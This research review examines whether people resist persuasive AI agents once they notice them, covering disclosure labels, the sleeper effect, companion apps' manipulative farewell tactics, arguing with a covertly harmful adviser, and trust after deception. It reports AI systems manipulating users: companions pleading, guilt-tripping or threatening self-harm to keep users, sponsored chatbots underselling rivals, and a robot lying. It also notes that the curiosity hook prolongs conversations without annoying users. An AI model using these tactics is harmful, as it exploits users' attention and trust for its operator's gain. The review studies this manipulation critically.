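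Noticing a persuasion attempt guarantees only awareness, the first condition for correcting its influence. Econlib's *overcoming bias* (2010) quotes Wilson and Brekke's summary of studies that drew people's attention to a possible bias. They found "a wide range of seemingly contradictory effects". Awareness removed the bias in some studies, while in others people adjusted too little. The other conditions may explain these mixed results, since a warning can meet all the conditions in one situation and only the first in another.

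The flags on the harmful adviser's replies came close to meeting all of these conditions. They explained both the tactic and the incentive behind it, and the harmful aim gave people a reason to resist. People could also correct their judgement simply by returning to the opinion they had held a few minutes earlier.

The campaign chatbot's instructions made the direction of its influence obvious, but not how much influence it should have had. The chatbot made about two checkable factual claims per message, and a typical conversation contained seven. A reader who knows that a campaign selected these facts should give them less weight as a set, because the campaign will have left out inconvenient ones. But a true and relevant fact is still a reason to change one's mind, whoever supplies it. Some of the 6.3 points of influence that survived may therefore be justified, and the goal should not be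 to reduce it to zero.

The shopping chatbot poses a harder problem because it undersold the alternatives. It attached caveats to them and described them in an average of 67 fewer words than the sponsored books. Suppose a shopper would give the sponsored novel 6 out of 10 and one of its rivals 7, given full and fair descriptions of both. The chatbot makes the novel look like an 8 and the rival like a 5. When she learns about the sponsor, she correctly takes two points off the novel, but it still beats the rival by a point. To choose well, she would also have to add two points to the rival, but she can't tell from the conversation that this book deserves them and the other three on the screen do not.

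A shopper who distrusts a chatbot can discount what it said, but she needs another source to learn what it left out. Salvi and colleagues asked their participants not to search the web for more information about the books. The controlled experiment required this, but it ruled out the most obvious way to check for omissions. A shopper at home could search if she thought it was worth the trouble.

Readers who saw the labels could have made a crude correction by avoiding every book marked "Sponsored". This would have reduced the chatbot's influence, as the researchers measured it, to zero, and readers would not have needed to estimate the bias. Most did not do this, and they had no strong reason to. Sponsorship does not make a book bad, and the chatbot had given them little reason to want any of the others. Sometimes it even presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality, which chatbots that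 had to conceal the sponsor could not do.

### Flattery that people see through

Some influence persists even when people know they should ignore it. In *Silicon Sycophants* (1997), B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had 41 people work on an interactive task with a computer. They led one group to believe that the computer's praise was a genuine evaluation of their work, told a second group that the praise had nothing to do with their performance, and gave a third only neutral feedback. The people who knew the praise was empty still felt better, thought they had performed better and liked the computer more than those who received neutral feedback. They reacted similarly to the people who thought the praise was sincere.

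The study had a small sample and measured feelings and opinions, so it cannot show that empty praise would have changed a purchase. Nobody was using the praise to sell anything, either, so participants had little reason to guard against it.

In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta gave participants compliments from a marketer with an obvious interest in flattering them. On reflection, participants discounted the compliments and rated the marketer less favourably. But their first, favourable reaction persisted alongside the considered opinion and had more influence on what followed. On this account, the first reaction may return when people who have corrected for flattery are not thinking about it.

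That affects how to read the result for the harmful adviser, which could use flattery. Smith and colleagues asked people to rate a statement on a slider just after the conversation, with the warnings fresh in their minds, so they measured considered opinions. The 3.3 points that remained may not reflect a warmer or more anxious feeling about the topic that could affect a later decision.

The other ratings may show such a gap. As Smith and colleagues point out, the flags lowered the adviser's ethics rating by 0.85 standard deviations, but lowered people's intention to act on its advice by only 0.52. People may have kept following advice they no longer trusted. Or they may have found some of the advice sensible, or never planned to do much about it.

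### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

Research on human advisers gives a more direct reason to be cautious about relying on disclosure. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar. The estimators saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, while their advisers could examine it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate, and others when the estimates were high. Some of the advisers who gained from high estimates had to disclose that.

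Estimators discounted the advice of advisers who disclosed the conflict of interest, but not by enough, and disclosure left the estimators worse off overall. Advisers gave higher and more biased suggestions when they knew that the estimators would learn about their incentive. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, and may feel entitled to exaggerate once they have given fair warning.

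Much like the readers choosing a book, the estimators knew which way the advice leaned but had little information of their own to judge how far. The chatbots, however, did not react to disclosure as the advisers had. Salvi and colleagues found that their models used almost the same tactics whether or not the books had labels, apart from occasionally presenting sponsorship as a recommendation. Sponsored descriptions were 64 words longer than the others with labels and 67 words longer without. The chatbot in the campaign experiment could not react, because it had no information about who had seen its instructions. Both experiments therefore show the effect of disclosure when the agent does not change its behavior. A company that has added the required label might well instruct its chatbot to push harder, and the disclosure would then have to offset that too.

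Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain reported in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, yet felt more pressure to follow it. If an adviser discloses that they earn a fee when the client accepts, the client knows that refusing would deny the adviser that fee, and refusing can also look like an accusation of dishonesty. People felt less pressure when a third party made the disclosure, when they could decide in private, or when they could change their decision later.

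Smith and colleagues cite both papers when they caution that disclosure alone does not reliably protect people from biased influence. But their own experiment avoided most of the pressure that Sah and colleagues describe. An interface gave the warnings instead of the adviser, and people recorded their beliefs on a survey page that the adviser could not see. The campaign experiment was similar in both respects. Results might be worse for an agent that announces its own interest in the conversation, especially a companion that users feel attached to, though none of the three experiments tested this. Many people would have no trouble refusing a shopping chatbot, but refusing a companion that has just explained what its maker stands to lose could feel unkind.

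### Whether the influence comes back

All three experiments measured influence within a single session. Some of the lost influence could return later if people remember an agent's arguments but forget why they distrusted it. Psychologists call this delayed increase in persuasion the sleeper effect, and they call the information that caused the doubt, such as a disclaimer or an untrustworthy source, a discounting cue.

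The idea dates from research on American soldiers in the Second World War. Carl Hovland and colleagues compared soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film with others who had not, and found that their opinions differed more nine weeks after the film than five days after it. Hovland first supposed that the soldiers had forgotten who made the film. But in later experiments, people could still name an untrustworthy source when asked. The revised explanation was that people remembered both the message and the source, but no longer connected the two when they thought about the subject.

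The sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive as time passes, has a poor replication record. A 1973 review concluded that it was so unreliable that researchers would do better to assume it did not exist. In 17 experiments published in 1988, Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues found it mostly when the discounting cue, which gives people a reason to doubt the message, came after the message. They suggested that the message and the cue work like two opposing messages, and that the influence of the later one fades faster.

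*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled the available data. People who had received a discounting cue became more persuaded over time by an average of 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that only just excluded zero. The typical experiment had 27 people in the group that received the cue, too few to detect even an effect of 0.2. Many of the failed replications are therefore weak evidence against the effect. The large effects reported in some experiments are also suspect, because small experiments often exaggerate the effects they find.

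As the theory predicts, the increase was larger when the message was persuasive in itself and the cue was strong enough to suppress its effect at first. It was also larger when people were able and motivated to think about the message and received the cue afterwards. In a 1978 experiment, a disclaimer wiped out the initial effect of a message in favour of a four-day working week, and agreement later rose by 0.44 standard deviations. A second message, about a traffic rule, had some effect despite its disclaimer, and agreement with it did not rise any further.

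The flagged adviser comes closest to meeting these conditions. Its arguments were persuasive without the flags, the flags suppressed nearly all of their effect, and each flag came with or after the reply it concerned. A sleeper effect is less likely with the campaign, because its card came before the conversation and its banner stayed on the screen throughout. Beliefs in the adviser experiment had a standard deviation of about 20 points before the conversation. Judging roughly from that figure, an average sleeper effect would add back less than two points, while one as large as in the four-day-week experiment would add back about nine and undo most of the protection the flags had provided. The average is the safer guess, but the older experiments used short written messages, and a conversation in which people discuss their own circumstances may be easier to remember.

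Ordinary persuasion usually fades, so unwarned people could also narrow the gap with warned people by drifting back toward their earlier views. A follow-up that found a smaller gap would need to check whether this had happened or the warned people had moved toward the agent's position.

### Possible reasons for the differences

How much each disclosure revealed may explain why some left more influence than others. Flags on individual tactics left the least influence, a card with the chatbot's instructions left more, and product labels with a general warning left the most. The campaign experiment provides direct evidence that content matters, because its two cards differed only in what they disclosed. It does not show that content explains the differences between experiments, which also varied in many other ways. For example, the flags called the adviser manipulative, while the warning to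 book readers said only that the AI would promote some products.

Timing explains the differences less well. The campaign's card and the shop's warning both appeared before the conversation, and both experiments kept a reminder on the screen, yet their results differed considerably. The adviser's users were the best protected even though they received their first notice latest. Feedback on each reply as it arrives may work better than a single card.

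Prior opinions fit the pattern better. The adviser's users began at about 36 or 37 on the 100-point scale, so most of them doubted the statement before the adviser argued for it. The campaign's participants began near 50 on average. Readers facing a catalogue of thousands of books would have had no opinion about most of them. A person who discovers that an agent is biased can return to an earlier opinion only if they had one before the conversation. The weakness in this explanation is that the adviser's users also had little confidence in their views, because the researchers had selected topics partly on that basis.

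The campaign experiment could have provided a test, but in the published analysis the researchers checked only whether starting opinions changed the effect of disclosure on anger and arguing back, not on persuasion. Their data are available, so the missing analysis would be easy to run.

Access to alternatives may matter even more. Someone who distrusts an argument for a policy can leave their rating unchanged, but readers in the book experiments had to pick a book, and the chatbot presented every option. This fits the finding that underselling predicted their choices better than praise did, although that evidence is correlational.

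Low detection explains most of the result with the books, so the case for the other explanations is weaker than it looks. The difference between the adviser and the campaign chatbot is harder to explain. It may come from the contents of the flags, from the adviser's harmful aim and emotional pressure, or partly from chance, given how much the two ranges overlap.

A single experiment could separate the explanations by varying them independently. Participants would choose something that matters more to them than an e-book, such as a laptop they would really receive, with the help of an agent instructed to promote randomly selected models. The researchers would randomly vary four things:

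- **Content:** participants would see no disclosure, a "Sponsored" label, a statement of the agent's goal, or the goal together with its tactics, including the way it undersells rivals.
- **Timing:** any disclosure would come either before the conversation or after the third reply.
- **Prior opinions:** half of the participants would study impartial descriptions and rank the laptops before meeting the agent.
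- **Access to alternatives:** half would have a button that opened an impartial description of every laptop during the conversation.

The agent would not know which version a participant was in. Another group would use an impartial agent, to show what people choose without persuasion. Everyone would rate all the laptops before and after the conversation and also choose one, so that opinions and choices could be compared. Questions about the agent's goal would have to come after the choice, to avoid prompting suspicion, and another round of ratings several weeks later would test for a sleeper effect. The experiment would need many thousands of participants to detect how the factors combine.

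If the content of a disclosure matters most, describing the tactics should protect people much more than a label does, with or without the button. If the main obstacle is missing information, even the fullest disclosure should help people little without the button, while a plain statement of the goal should help those who have it a good deal. A large benefit from ranking the laptops beforehand would suggest that prior opinions matter most. If all the disclosures worked equally well among the people who noticed them, the results of existing experiments would differ mostly because of how many people noticed.

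## Whether users who notice leave, argue or stay

A user who notices that an agent is trying to persuade them can end the conversation, argue or carry on as before. A shop wants its chatbot to sell books, so a shopper who argues and then buys nothing hasn't done what the shop wanted. A companion app's maker wants people to keep talking, so a user who fully recognizes the companion's pleading as a tactic, but spends ten minutes complaining about it, is still doing what the company wants.

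Leaving can mean closing one conversation or giving up the app for good. Researchers have observed people closing conversations, but most of the evidence about giving up an app comes from asking people what they would do.

### What companions write when someone says goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They found a goodbye in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion. Longer conversations were more likely to include one, and more than half of the longest did. A company can therefore treat a goodbye as a sign that a user, often a heavily engaged one, is about to leave.

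The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. They had the language model GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and send a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. The percentages are shares of the manipulative replies and add up to more than 100 because some replies used more than one tactic.

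- **Premature exit (34%)** suggests that the user is leaving too soon.
- **Emotional neglect (21%)** implies that leaving will hurt the companion, as in "I exist solely for you, remember?"
- **Pressure to respond (20%)** puts questions to the user that seem to demand an answer.
- **The curiosity hook (16%)**, which the researchers call fear of missing out, hints at something to gain by staying, such as a selfie the companion has just taken.
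- **Restraint (13%)** describes the companion physically holding the user back, or implies that the user needs its permission to go.
- **Ignoring the goodbye (3%)** means carrying on as if the user had not sent it.

PolyBuzz used at least one of these tactics in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5%, Chai in 13.5% and Flourish in none. The first five apps average 37.4%. The paper's abstract gives 37% as the share of all 1,200 farewells, but with Flourish included it would be 31.2%.

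The audit does not show that any company instructed its companions to plead with users to stay. Character.ai advertises millions of characters made by its users, and a model playing a jealous boyfriend might plead without any instruction from the company. Either way, the company gains from the extra time users spend in the app, and it could stop the pleading. Flourish, which belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium add-ons at the time, suggests that a companion can let users leave without pleading, although it is only one app.

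### What people did after the reply

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then send a goodbye. Jessie replied with either a plain farewell or one of five tactics, which were all those from the audit except ignoring the goodbye, in wording taken from the real apps. People could then press a button to end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

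The researchers also read 250 of the conversations, 50 for each tactic, in which the person had written back at least once. They coded whether people were curious, polite or negative, and a message could count as more than one.

| Jessie's reply | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Curious | Polite | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 0.23 | 16 | not coded | not coded | not coded |
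| Curiosity hook | 3.60 | 98 | 100% | 22.4% | 4.1% |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 13.0% | 43.5% | 32.6% |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 23.9% | 39.1% | 10.9% |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 10.6% | 55.3% | 6.4% |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 2.1% | 54.2% | 20.8% |

All five tactics kept people longer than the plain farewell did. The curiosity hook was by far the most effective, though Jessie only mentioned wanting to say one more thing. People varied widely in how long they stayed. After the hook, the average was 98 seconds with a standard deviation of 109, so some people left almost at once while others stayed for several minutes.

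The last three columns cover only people who replied. They leave out anyone who recognised the tactic and pressed the button without replying, and those people may have noticed it most clearly. The experiment did not ask participants whether they thought Jessie was manipulating them, so it shows how the tactics affected people in general but not whether noticing them made a difference.

### Anger and curiosity

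After the conversation, participants rated how angry, curious, guilty and pleased they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. The researchers used these ratings in a statistical model to see which feelings could explain the extra engagement.

Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five tactics, but not the extra time. This pattern fits people sending a sharp reply and then leaving. One wrote "Are you threatening me?" after Jessie grabbed them by the arm. When Jessie claimed to exist only for them, another replied "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Both replies look like reactance, but an app that counts messages would record them as engagement.

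Curiosity accounted for some of the extra messages, words and time after the hook. Everyone in the coded sample who answered the hook wanted to know what Jessie had to say, and replies like "Sure what is it?" were typical. These messages averaged about five words, compared with about ten after restraint. People stayed longer because each short question brought another answer.

Neither enjoyment nor guilt appeared to explain the extra engagement after any of the tactics. The researchers had expected guilt not to explain it, because people feel guilt mostly toward those they are close to and participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes.

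The evidence that these feelings influenced users is weaker than the evidence that the tactics did. The researchers assigned the replies at random but could not assign the feelings, which they asked about only after the conversation ended. Someone who had stayed for five minutes might conclude that they must have been curious.

A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the hook with a plain farewell after conversations of 5 or 15 minutes. The hook worked equally well after both. Curiosity again accounted for some of the extra time and messages, but at most about seven seconds and a third of a message. If the hook's total effect was similar to that in the first experiment, where it added 82 seconds and more than three messages, reported curiosity explains less than a tenth of it. The researchers say that curiosity also explained the extra words, but their confidence intervals for words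 include zero. Perhaps people answer "one more thing" almost automatically, as they would if a person said it, without feeling especially curious.

### Politeness toward a machine

Of the people who wrote back, 75.4% repeated that they were leaving, and 42.8% were polite about it. One participant told Jessie, the AI companion, "You have been more than enough" after it asked whether it mattered to them. Another offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST" when Jessie refused to let them go. These people understood that the companion was trying to get them to stay, and they kept writing even though most of them intended to leave.

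De Freitas and colleagues explain this by the etiquette of human goodbyes. People usually close a conversation together, over several turns, and it is rude to leave while the other person is still speaking. When an AI companion answers a goodbye with a question, it reopens the conversation, and a polite user has to close it again. Each polite reply gives the companion another chance to persuade the user to stay.

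The coders inferred politeness from the wording, and nobody asked participants why they were polite. Some may have typed "take care" out of habit, or because they knew researchers would read it. But politeness was most common after the premature exit and emotional neglect tactics, which appeal to the user's consideration for the companion. Guilt did not explain the extra engagement after those tactics, so habitual good manners seem a likelier explanation than remorse.

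People can treat a machine this way without believing that it has feelings. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that knowing they are talking to a chatbot does not change how users' brains respond. If so, reminding users that a companion is an AI would do little to help them leave. Telling them that nobody will mind if they close the app without answering might help more.

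### Intending to quit

A tactic that keeps people for another minute could still cost a company money if it makes them leave permanently. De Freitas and colleagues tested this by asking 1,137 people to imagine using an app from a fictional company, Companiona. Participants read one exchange in which the user said goodbye and the companion replied, then rated their likely reactions from 0 to 100. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the neutral reply.

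| Companion's reply | Would quit the app | Would speak badly of it | Company is liable | Company deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 45.6 | 35.5 | 58.0 | 16.6 |
| Restraint | 73.8* | 67.3* | 76.0* | 37.4* |
| Emotional neglect | 70.0* | 62.1* | 75.7* | 31.0* |
| Pressure to respond | 60.2* | 52.0* | 60.7 | 20.5 |
| Premature exit | 47.9 | 39.2 | 65.8* | 16.2 |
| Curiosity hook | 43.0 | 35.6 | 63.8 | 17.2 |

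Coercive and needy replies made the ratings much worse, but the hook did not significantly worsen any of the four. Participants still rated all five tactics, including the hook, as significantly more manipulative than the neutral reply. They recognised some manipulation in the hook but did not mind it enough to want to leave.

The neutral reply may have been a slightly unfair baseline. It read "Okay. That's all for now", which is rather curt for a companion, and participants' intention to quit after it was already close to the middle of the scale. Compared with a warmer goodbye, the hook might have raised that intention somewhat. But it could hardly have raised it as much as restraint does, and it kept people talking much longer. A company that wanted to prolong conversations without annoying its users would have good reason to choose the hook.

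De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting manipulation when a companion uses the hook. That seems to conflict with the ratings, but the participants who gave them were reading someone else's conversation and answering questions about manipulation. A user who has just read that Jessie has something to tell them is probably wondering what it is. Campbell and Kirmani found a similar difference between people who watch a salesperson and customers who are busy dealing with one.

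If that is right, people who stop to think about the companion's motive should be less inclined to stay. In a summary for a Harvard webinar in April 2026, De Freitas and colleagues also reported that perceived manipulative intent suppresses curiosity-driven engagement, and called this "an important cognitive defense". This is the most direct evidence that noticing can help people leave a companion. The summary doesn't describe the test's design or give the size of the effect, so it is unclear whether the researchers drew people's attention to the motive or only found that suspicious people stayed for less time.

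### Actually quitting

None of these experiments observed anyone giving up a companion app. Participants in the last one had never used Companiona, so they had nothing to lose by saying they would stop, while a real user would lose months of conversation and a companion that remembers them. People also say many things about products that they never act on, and an intention to quit may soon fade.

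The researchers saw some unprompted criticism. After the first experiment, a participant posted a screenshot of Jessie's reply on Reddit, where others who had taken part called the companion "clingy" and "possessive". One wrote that it "gave me the ICK". This shows that some people do complain in public, as the ratings suggest they would. But these participants had already finished the study, so they had no companion to leave.

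A company that runs a companion app could test whether its usual goodbyes drive people away by randomly choosing some regular users to get plain goodbyes instead, then counting how many in each group still use the app six months later. A brief survey of both groups could show whether the users who found the usual goodbyes manipulative were the ones who left. Without such a comparison, even a high rate of quitting would be hard to interpret, because people also quit these apps when they are bored, have met someone or do not want to pay.

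### Arguing with the agent

Arguing makes more sense with an adviser than with a companion, because the user may still want advice. To study how people argued with their harmful adviser, Smith and colleagues sorted 1,927 messages from the 238 people who had its tactics flagged for them into 16 strategies in five groups. They then correlated the share of each person's messages in each group with how far that person's belief had moved toward the adviser's goal.

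| What the message did | Share of messages | Correlation with belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| Carried on without resisting | 40.5% | .28 |
| Disputed the content | 28.4% | −.13 |
| Asked for a different sort of answer, or refused a request | 24.0% | −.13 |
| Expressed disbelief, unease or anger | 7.0% | −.22 |
| Challenged the adviser's motive | 4.6% | −.08 (n.s.) |

People disputed the adviser's claims about six times as often as they questioned its motives. "Provide citations" was a typical demand, while messages like "it feels like you are steering me to only that option" were much rarer. The flags had told these users about the hidden incentive, so they knew enough to challenge it. Perhaps they thought it pointless to accuse a chatbot, or found the claims easier to answer. Asking for a source gives users something they can judge, but asking about a motive is less useful because a dishonest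 adviser will deny having one.

The 40.5% figure is a poor measure of how people behave after a warning. The total works out at about eight messages per person, so it seems to include the three or so that each person sent before the first warning. If all of those early messages were cooperative, only about one in 20 of the later ones was. The true share is presumably higher, but it can't be calculated from the published figures.

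Some of the messages counted as resistance may not be resistance. Nearly half of the messages in the third group were requests for the adviser to be more specific, such as "Can you name like specific stocks or etfs". A user who asks this while the adviser is steering them toward risky investments may be about to take the advice.

The correlations do not show that arguing protects people from persuasion. People who were already harder to persuade would argue more and change their beliefs less, even if arguing made no difference. The adviser also had instructions to back off when a user resisted, so people who argued may have faced less pressure. And people whose minds were already changing would have had less to object to as the conversation went on. The correlations are also weak. The strongest, .28, accounts for about 8% of the variation in belief shift, and the correlation for requesting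 a different sort of answer disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis using ranks.

People who challenged the adviser's motive more often did not move reliably more or less toward the adviser's goal, but they changed their beliefs less in either direction (−.15). They may have stopped treating the adviser as a source of information at all. So few messages challenged the motive, though, that this result could easily be chance.

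Smith and colleagues did not code the messages of people who were shown no flags, so they cannot tell whether the flags led people to argue more. In the campaign experiment, reading the chatbot's instructions did lead people to argue more.

The adviser experiment also could not show whether flags make people leave, because it required a minimum number of messages. The researchers worry that an interface like theirs might become a "protective honeypot", which warns people about an agent while giving them the impression that it is safe to keep talking to it. Some users would have done best to close the window at the first flag and ask someone else.

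People can also change what they do without showing any sign that they noticed the manipulation. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics at set points. Some of them had a browser tool that warned them when it detected a tactic. They followed 53.7% of steered recommendations, compared with 71.7% among people with no tool. Yet people who got warnings did not flag manipulative replies significantly more often than the others, or report more awareness of them, and 80% of all participants flagged none. Some may have noticed but not bothered to flag anything. Each group had only about 30 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

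Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which shoppers recognised that an assistant was steering them and still often picked the product it promoted.

### Whether attachment keeps people from leaving

The people who said goodbye to Jessie had no earlier relationship with it, but many real users have known their companions for months. De Freitas found in earlier research that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). In another study, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member. They also expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology they were asked about, but less than losing a pet.

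De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, uses attachment theory to explain why such users might find it hard to leave. The theory holds that people have an inborn tendency to seek comfort from particular others when distressed, and a separate tendency to comfort others who seem to need it. A companion that listens every night appeals to the first tendency, and if it begs the user not to leave, it appeals to the second as well. A user who closes the app then gives up a source of comfort and abandons someone who appears to be suffering.

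Based on the theory, De Freitas predicts that pleading will hold attached users longer than it held the people who met Jessie, but the farewell experiments do not test this. The comparison of 5 and 15 minutes comes closest, but neither is long enough to form an attachment, and it used only the curiosity hook, which does not depend on sympathy. Guilt might well matter more after a year than after 15 minutes, but regular users might also learn to ignore the pleading.

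*Digital Companionship* (2025) reports that knowing a companion was artificial did not make users less emotionally invested in it. But a user who accepts that the companion is a machine could still be hurt to learn that its affection served a company's revenue.

There is little evidence about long-term users who see the company's interest and stay. In the most relevant study, *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults about their romances with AI companions and collected excerpts from many of their chats. Ten of the relationships were ongoing.

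Two of the women who stayed had noticed the commercial motive. One, aged 23, said her companion would pick fights and block her, so that winning it back used up her free messages and she had to pay for more. She also thought that it "probably really did love me". The other, aged 20, had been with her companion for more than a year. She said its unprompted messages might "partly be the platform trying to nudge me into chatting", but she had come to think that it needed company more than she did, because it could feel alive only while they talked. Friestad and Wright's change of meaning, in which people come to see a friendly remark as a tactic once they recognise its purpose, had happened only partly, because both women blamed the company for the tactic but still loved the companion that used it.

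The second woman also argued. When her companion kept turning conversations toward sex, she told it she disliked this, and it replied that sexuality was part of its nature. Another participant disliked her companion's possessiveness and its jealousy of her real boyfriend. She tried to appease the companion by calling the boyfriend her "boy best friend", and it responded a little better.

A 20-year-old man wanted to leave the app Kindroid but could not stay away because its moving, talking characters seemed so alive. He does not appear to have felt manipulated, so his case is evidence of how strongly an app can attract a user, but not of how people react when they notice an attempt to persuade them.

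One woman left her AI companion because of how it behaved. It had insulted her, told her what to wear, and threatened to kill itself when she tried to end the relationship. She told the researchers that she was afraid to try another AI relationship. Her case fits the ratings in which coercive replies made people want to quit. But another user had based the character on a mentally ill man in a novel, so the threat may have come from the role and not from anything the company wanted.

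Chen and Hiniker recruited people through social media, some of whom had already posted about their relationships, and participants chose which excerpts to share. People who had noticed a tactic early and deleted the app within a week would have been unlikely to volunteer. The interviews therefore show that some users recognise a company's motive and stay, but not how common this is or whether those users would have stayed longer if they had not noticed. Users can also leave for reasons that have little to do with noticing. A Replika user who decided to delete the app once her exams were over recalled that its farewell made her "second-guess everything", but she left because she no longer needed its support.

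## Whether trust returns after the motive is exposed

Users who keep talking to an agent after discovering its motive may no longer trust it. Whether they rely on it again depends partly on what the agent or its operator does next.

Whether trust returns also depends a lot on how users interpret the breach. If a chatbot gives the wrong publication date for a novel, people will doubt its ability. But if it poses as neutral while recommending the novel because a publisher is paying, most people will see the breach as dishonest, which makes it an integrity violation.

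### Why one lie counts for more than one mistake

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) uses a model that Reeder and Brewer proposed in 1979 to explain why trust is harder to regain after dishonesty than after incompetence. People assume that only competent people can perform brilliantly but that even they sometimes fail, so a single failure counts for little. But they expect honest people never to cheat, and they assume that dishonest people often behave honestly, when it pays or when someone is watching. A single dishonest act therefore counts heavily, and later honest acts do little to offset it.

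For a shopping chatbot, this means ten correct answers could make up for a wrong one. Ten fair recommendations after a sponsorship scandal would reassure people less, because a chatbot that still had sponsors would also be fair about products its sponsors didn't sell.

Kim and colleagues compared apology with denial as responses to an accusation. They asked 200 business students to play a manager hiring a senior tax accountant and watch a video of a job interview. In the video, the recruiter said that the applicant had reportedly understated a client's capital gains in her last job. In some versions she had reportedly done this because she did not know the tax rules, and in others on purpose. The applicant then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics. In a second experiment, 444 students also read a ruling from the state accountancy board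 that found her guilty or cleared her. The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales.

| Accusation | Integrity after apology | Integrity after denial | Would hire after apology | Would hire after denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, unproved | 5.32 | 4.27 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| Dishonesty, unproved | 2.73 | 4.39 | 3.57 | 4.45 |
| Ignorance, found guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Dishonesty, found guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.82 |
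| Dishonesty, cleared | 3.39 | 5.30 | 4.38 | 5.67 |

When the accusation was dishonesty and nobody could prove it, denial worked much better than an apology, which confirmed her guilt. An agent whose motive has been exposed is closer to the fourth row, where neither response improved her perceived integrity. People were still more willing to hire her if she had apologised than if the board had shown her denial to be false. An operator that admits to a hidden sponsor might likewise keep some customers without persuading them that it is honest.

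These results also give a guilty party a reason to lie. A false denial works well until someone disproves it, and on most of the measures it then does little more damage than an immediate confession would have. Kim and colleagues worried about this incentive. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) found that refusing to comment is a poor response to an accusation of dishonesty because, like an apology, it leaves the question of guilt unanswered.

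### What a lie cost in a repeated game

The students in those experiments had never relied on the applicant and lost nothing from what she did. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) studied people who had money at stake. Their 262 participants played seven rounds of a trust game with a partner whose moves the researchers had scripted. In each round, participants received $6 and could keep it or pass it to the partner. If they passed it, the money tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to return.

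The partner returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every round after that. Before each of the first two rounds, half of the players received a note falsely promising $12. Before the third round, the partner sent an apology, a promise to return $9 every time, both, or neither.

Players who had lost money without being lied to recovered their trust well once the partner began to pay. Among players who received no apology or promise, the lie still lowered the estimated probability of passing the money by 36 percentage points in the sixth round. The promise raised that probability in the third round by 58 points for players who had not been lied to, but by only about 7 points for those who had. The apology made no significant difference to either group. At the end, players who had received a lie, an apology and a promise rated the partner's trustworthiness at an average of 2.64 out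 of 7, compared with 4.85 for those who had received the apology and promise without the lie.

Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust harmed by deception never fully recovers. However, they observed only that it had not recovered after a few honest rounds, and they extrapolated the long-term estimate. The apology may also have been weak, since it did not mention the lie or offer any money back. But the design made recovery easier than in ordinary life, because players who kept their $6 still learned what the partner would have returned. Someone who deletes an app will not find out that it has improved.

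The lasting distrust also cost the players money. The partner really had changed, so anyone who kept the $6 in the later rounds gave up $3 each time.

### Robots that lied or kept failing

In *Lying About Lying* (2023), Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard tested apologies from a robot that had lied. According to SciTechDaily, 341 people took part online and 20 in person. They drove a simulated car to get a friend to hospital, and a robot assistant warned them of police ahead and advised them to keep to the speed limit. When they arrived, they learned that there had been no police. The robot then gave one of several replies, some of which admitted the deception.

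No reply fully restored trust, but a bare "I'm sorry" that did not admit to lying worked best. People tend to assume that false information from a robot is a malfunction, so this apology probably let them treat the lie as an error, which Kim and colleagues' work suggests is easier to forgive. When the robot did admit the lie, explaining why it had lied worked better than apologising alone. The robot said it had feared the driver would be reckless. A commercial agent that explained itself might do worse, because a sponsor's money is a less kind motive.

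In an experiment described by the University of Michigan, Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert had 164 people check the work of a robot that loaded boxes and sometimes picked the wrong one. The robot apologised, denied the error, explained it or promised to do better. Their later paper, *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), tested the same four responses over several mistakes, with 240 participants according to Innovation Toronto. After three mistakes, none fully restored trust. Robert warned in a University of Michigan summary that people may work around a robot they distrust, giving it no chance to do better.

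*When Robots Say No* (2025) points out that the robot kept making mistakes, so trust may not have had time to recover between them, whereas the partner in Schweitzer and colleagues' study stopped cheating after two rounds. Actions may also restore trust better than words. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites a study in which people trusted a robot more when it tried to fix its failure, even imperfectly, than when it did nothing. But these robots were incompetent, and it is not clear that users would respond the same way to one that had deceived them.

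### Language models that correct themselves

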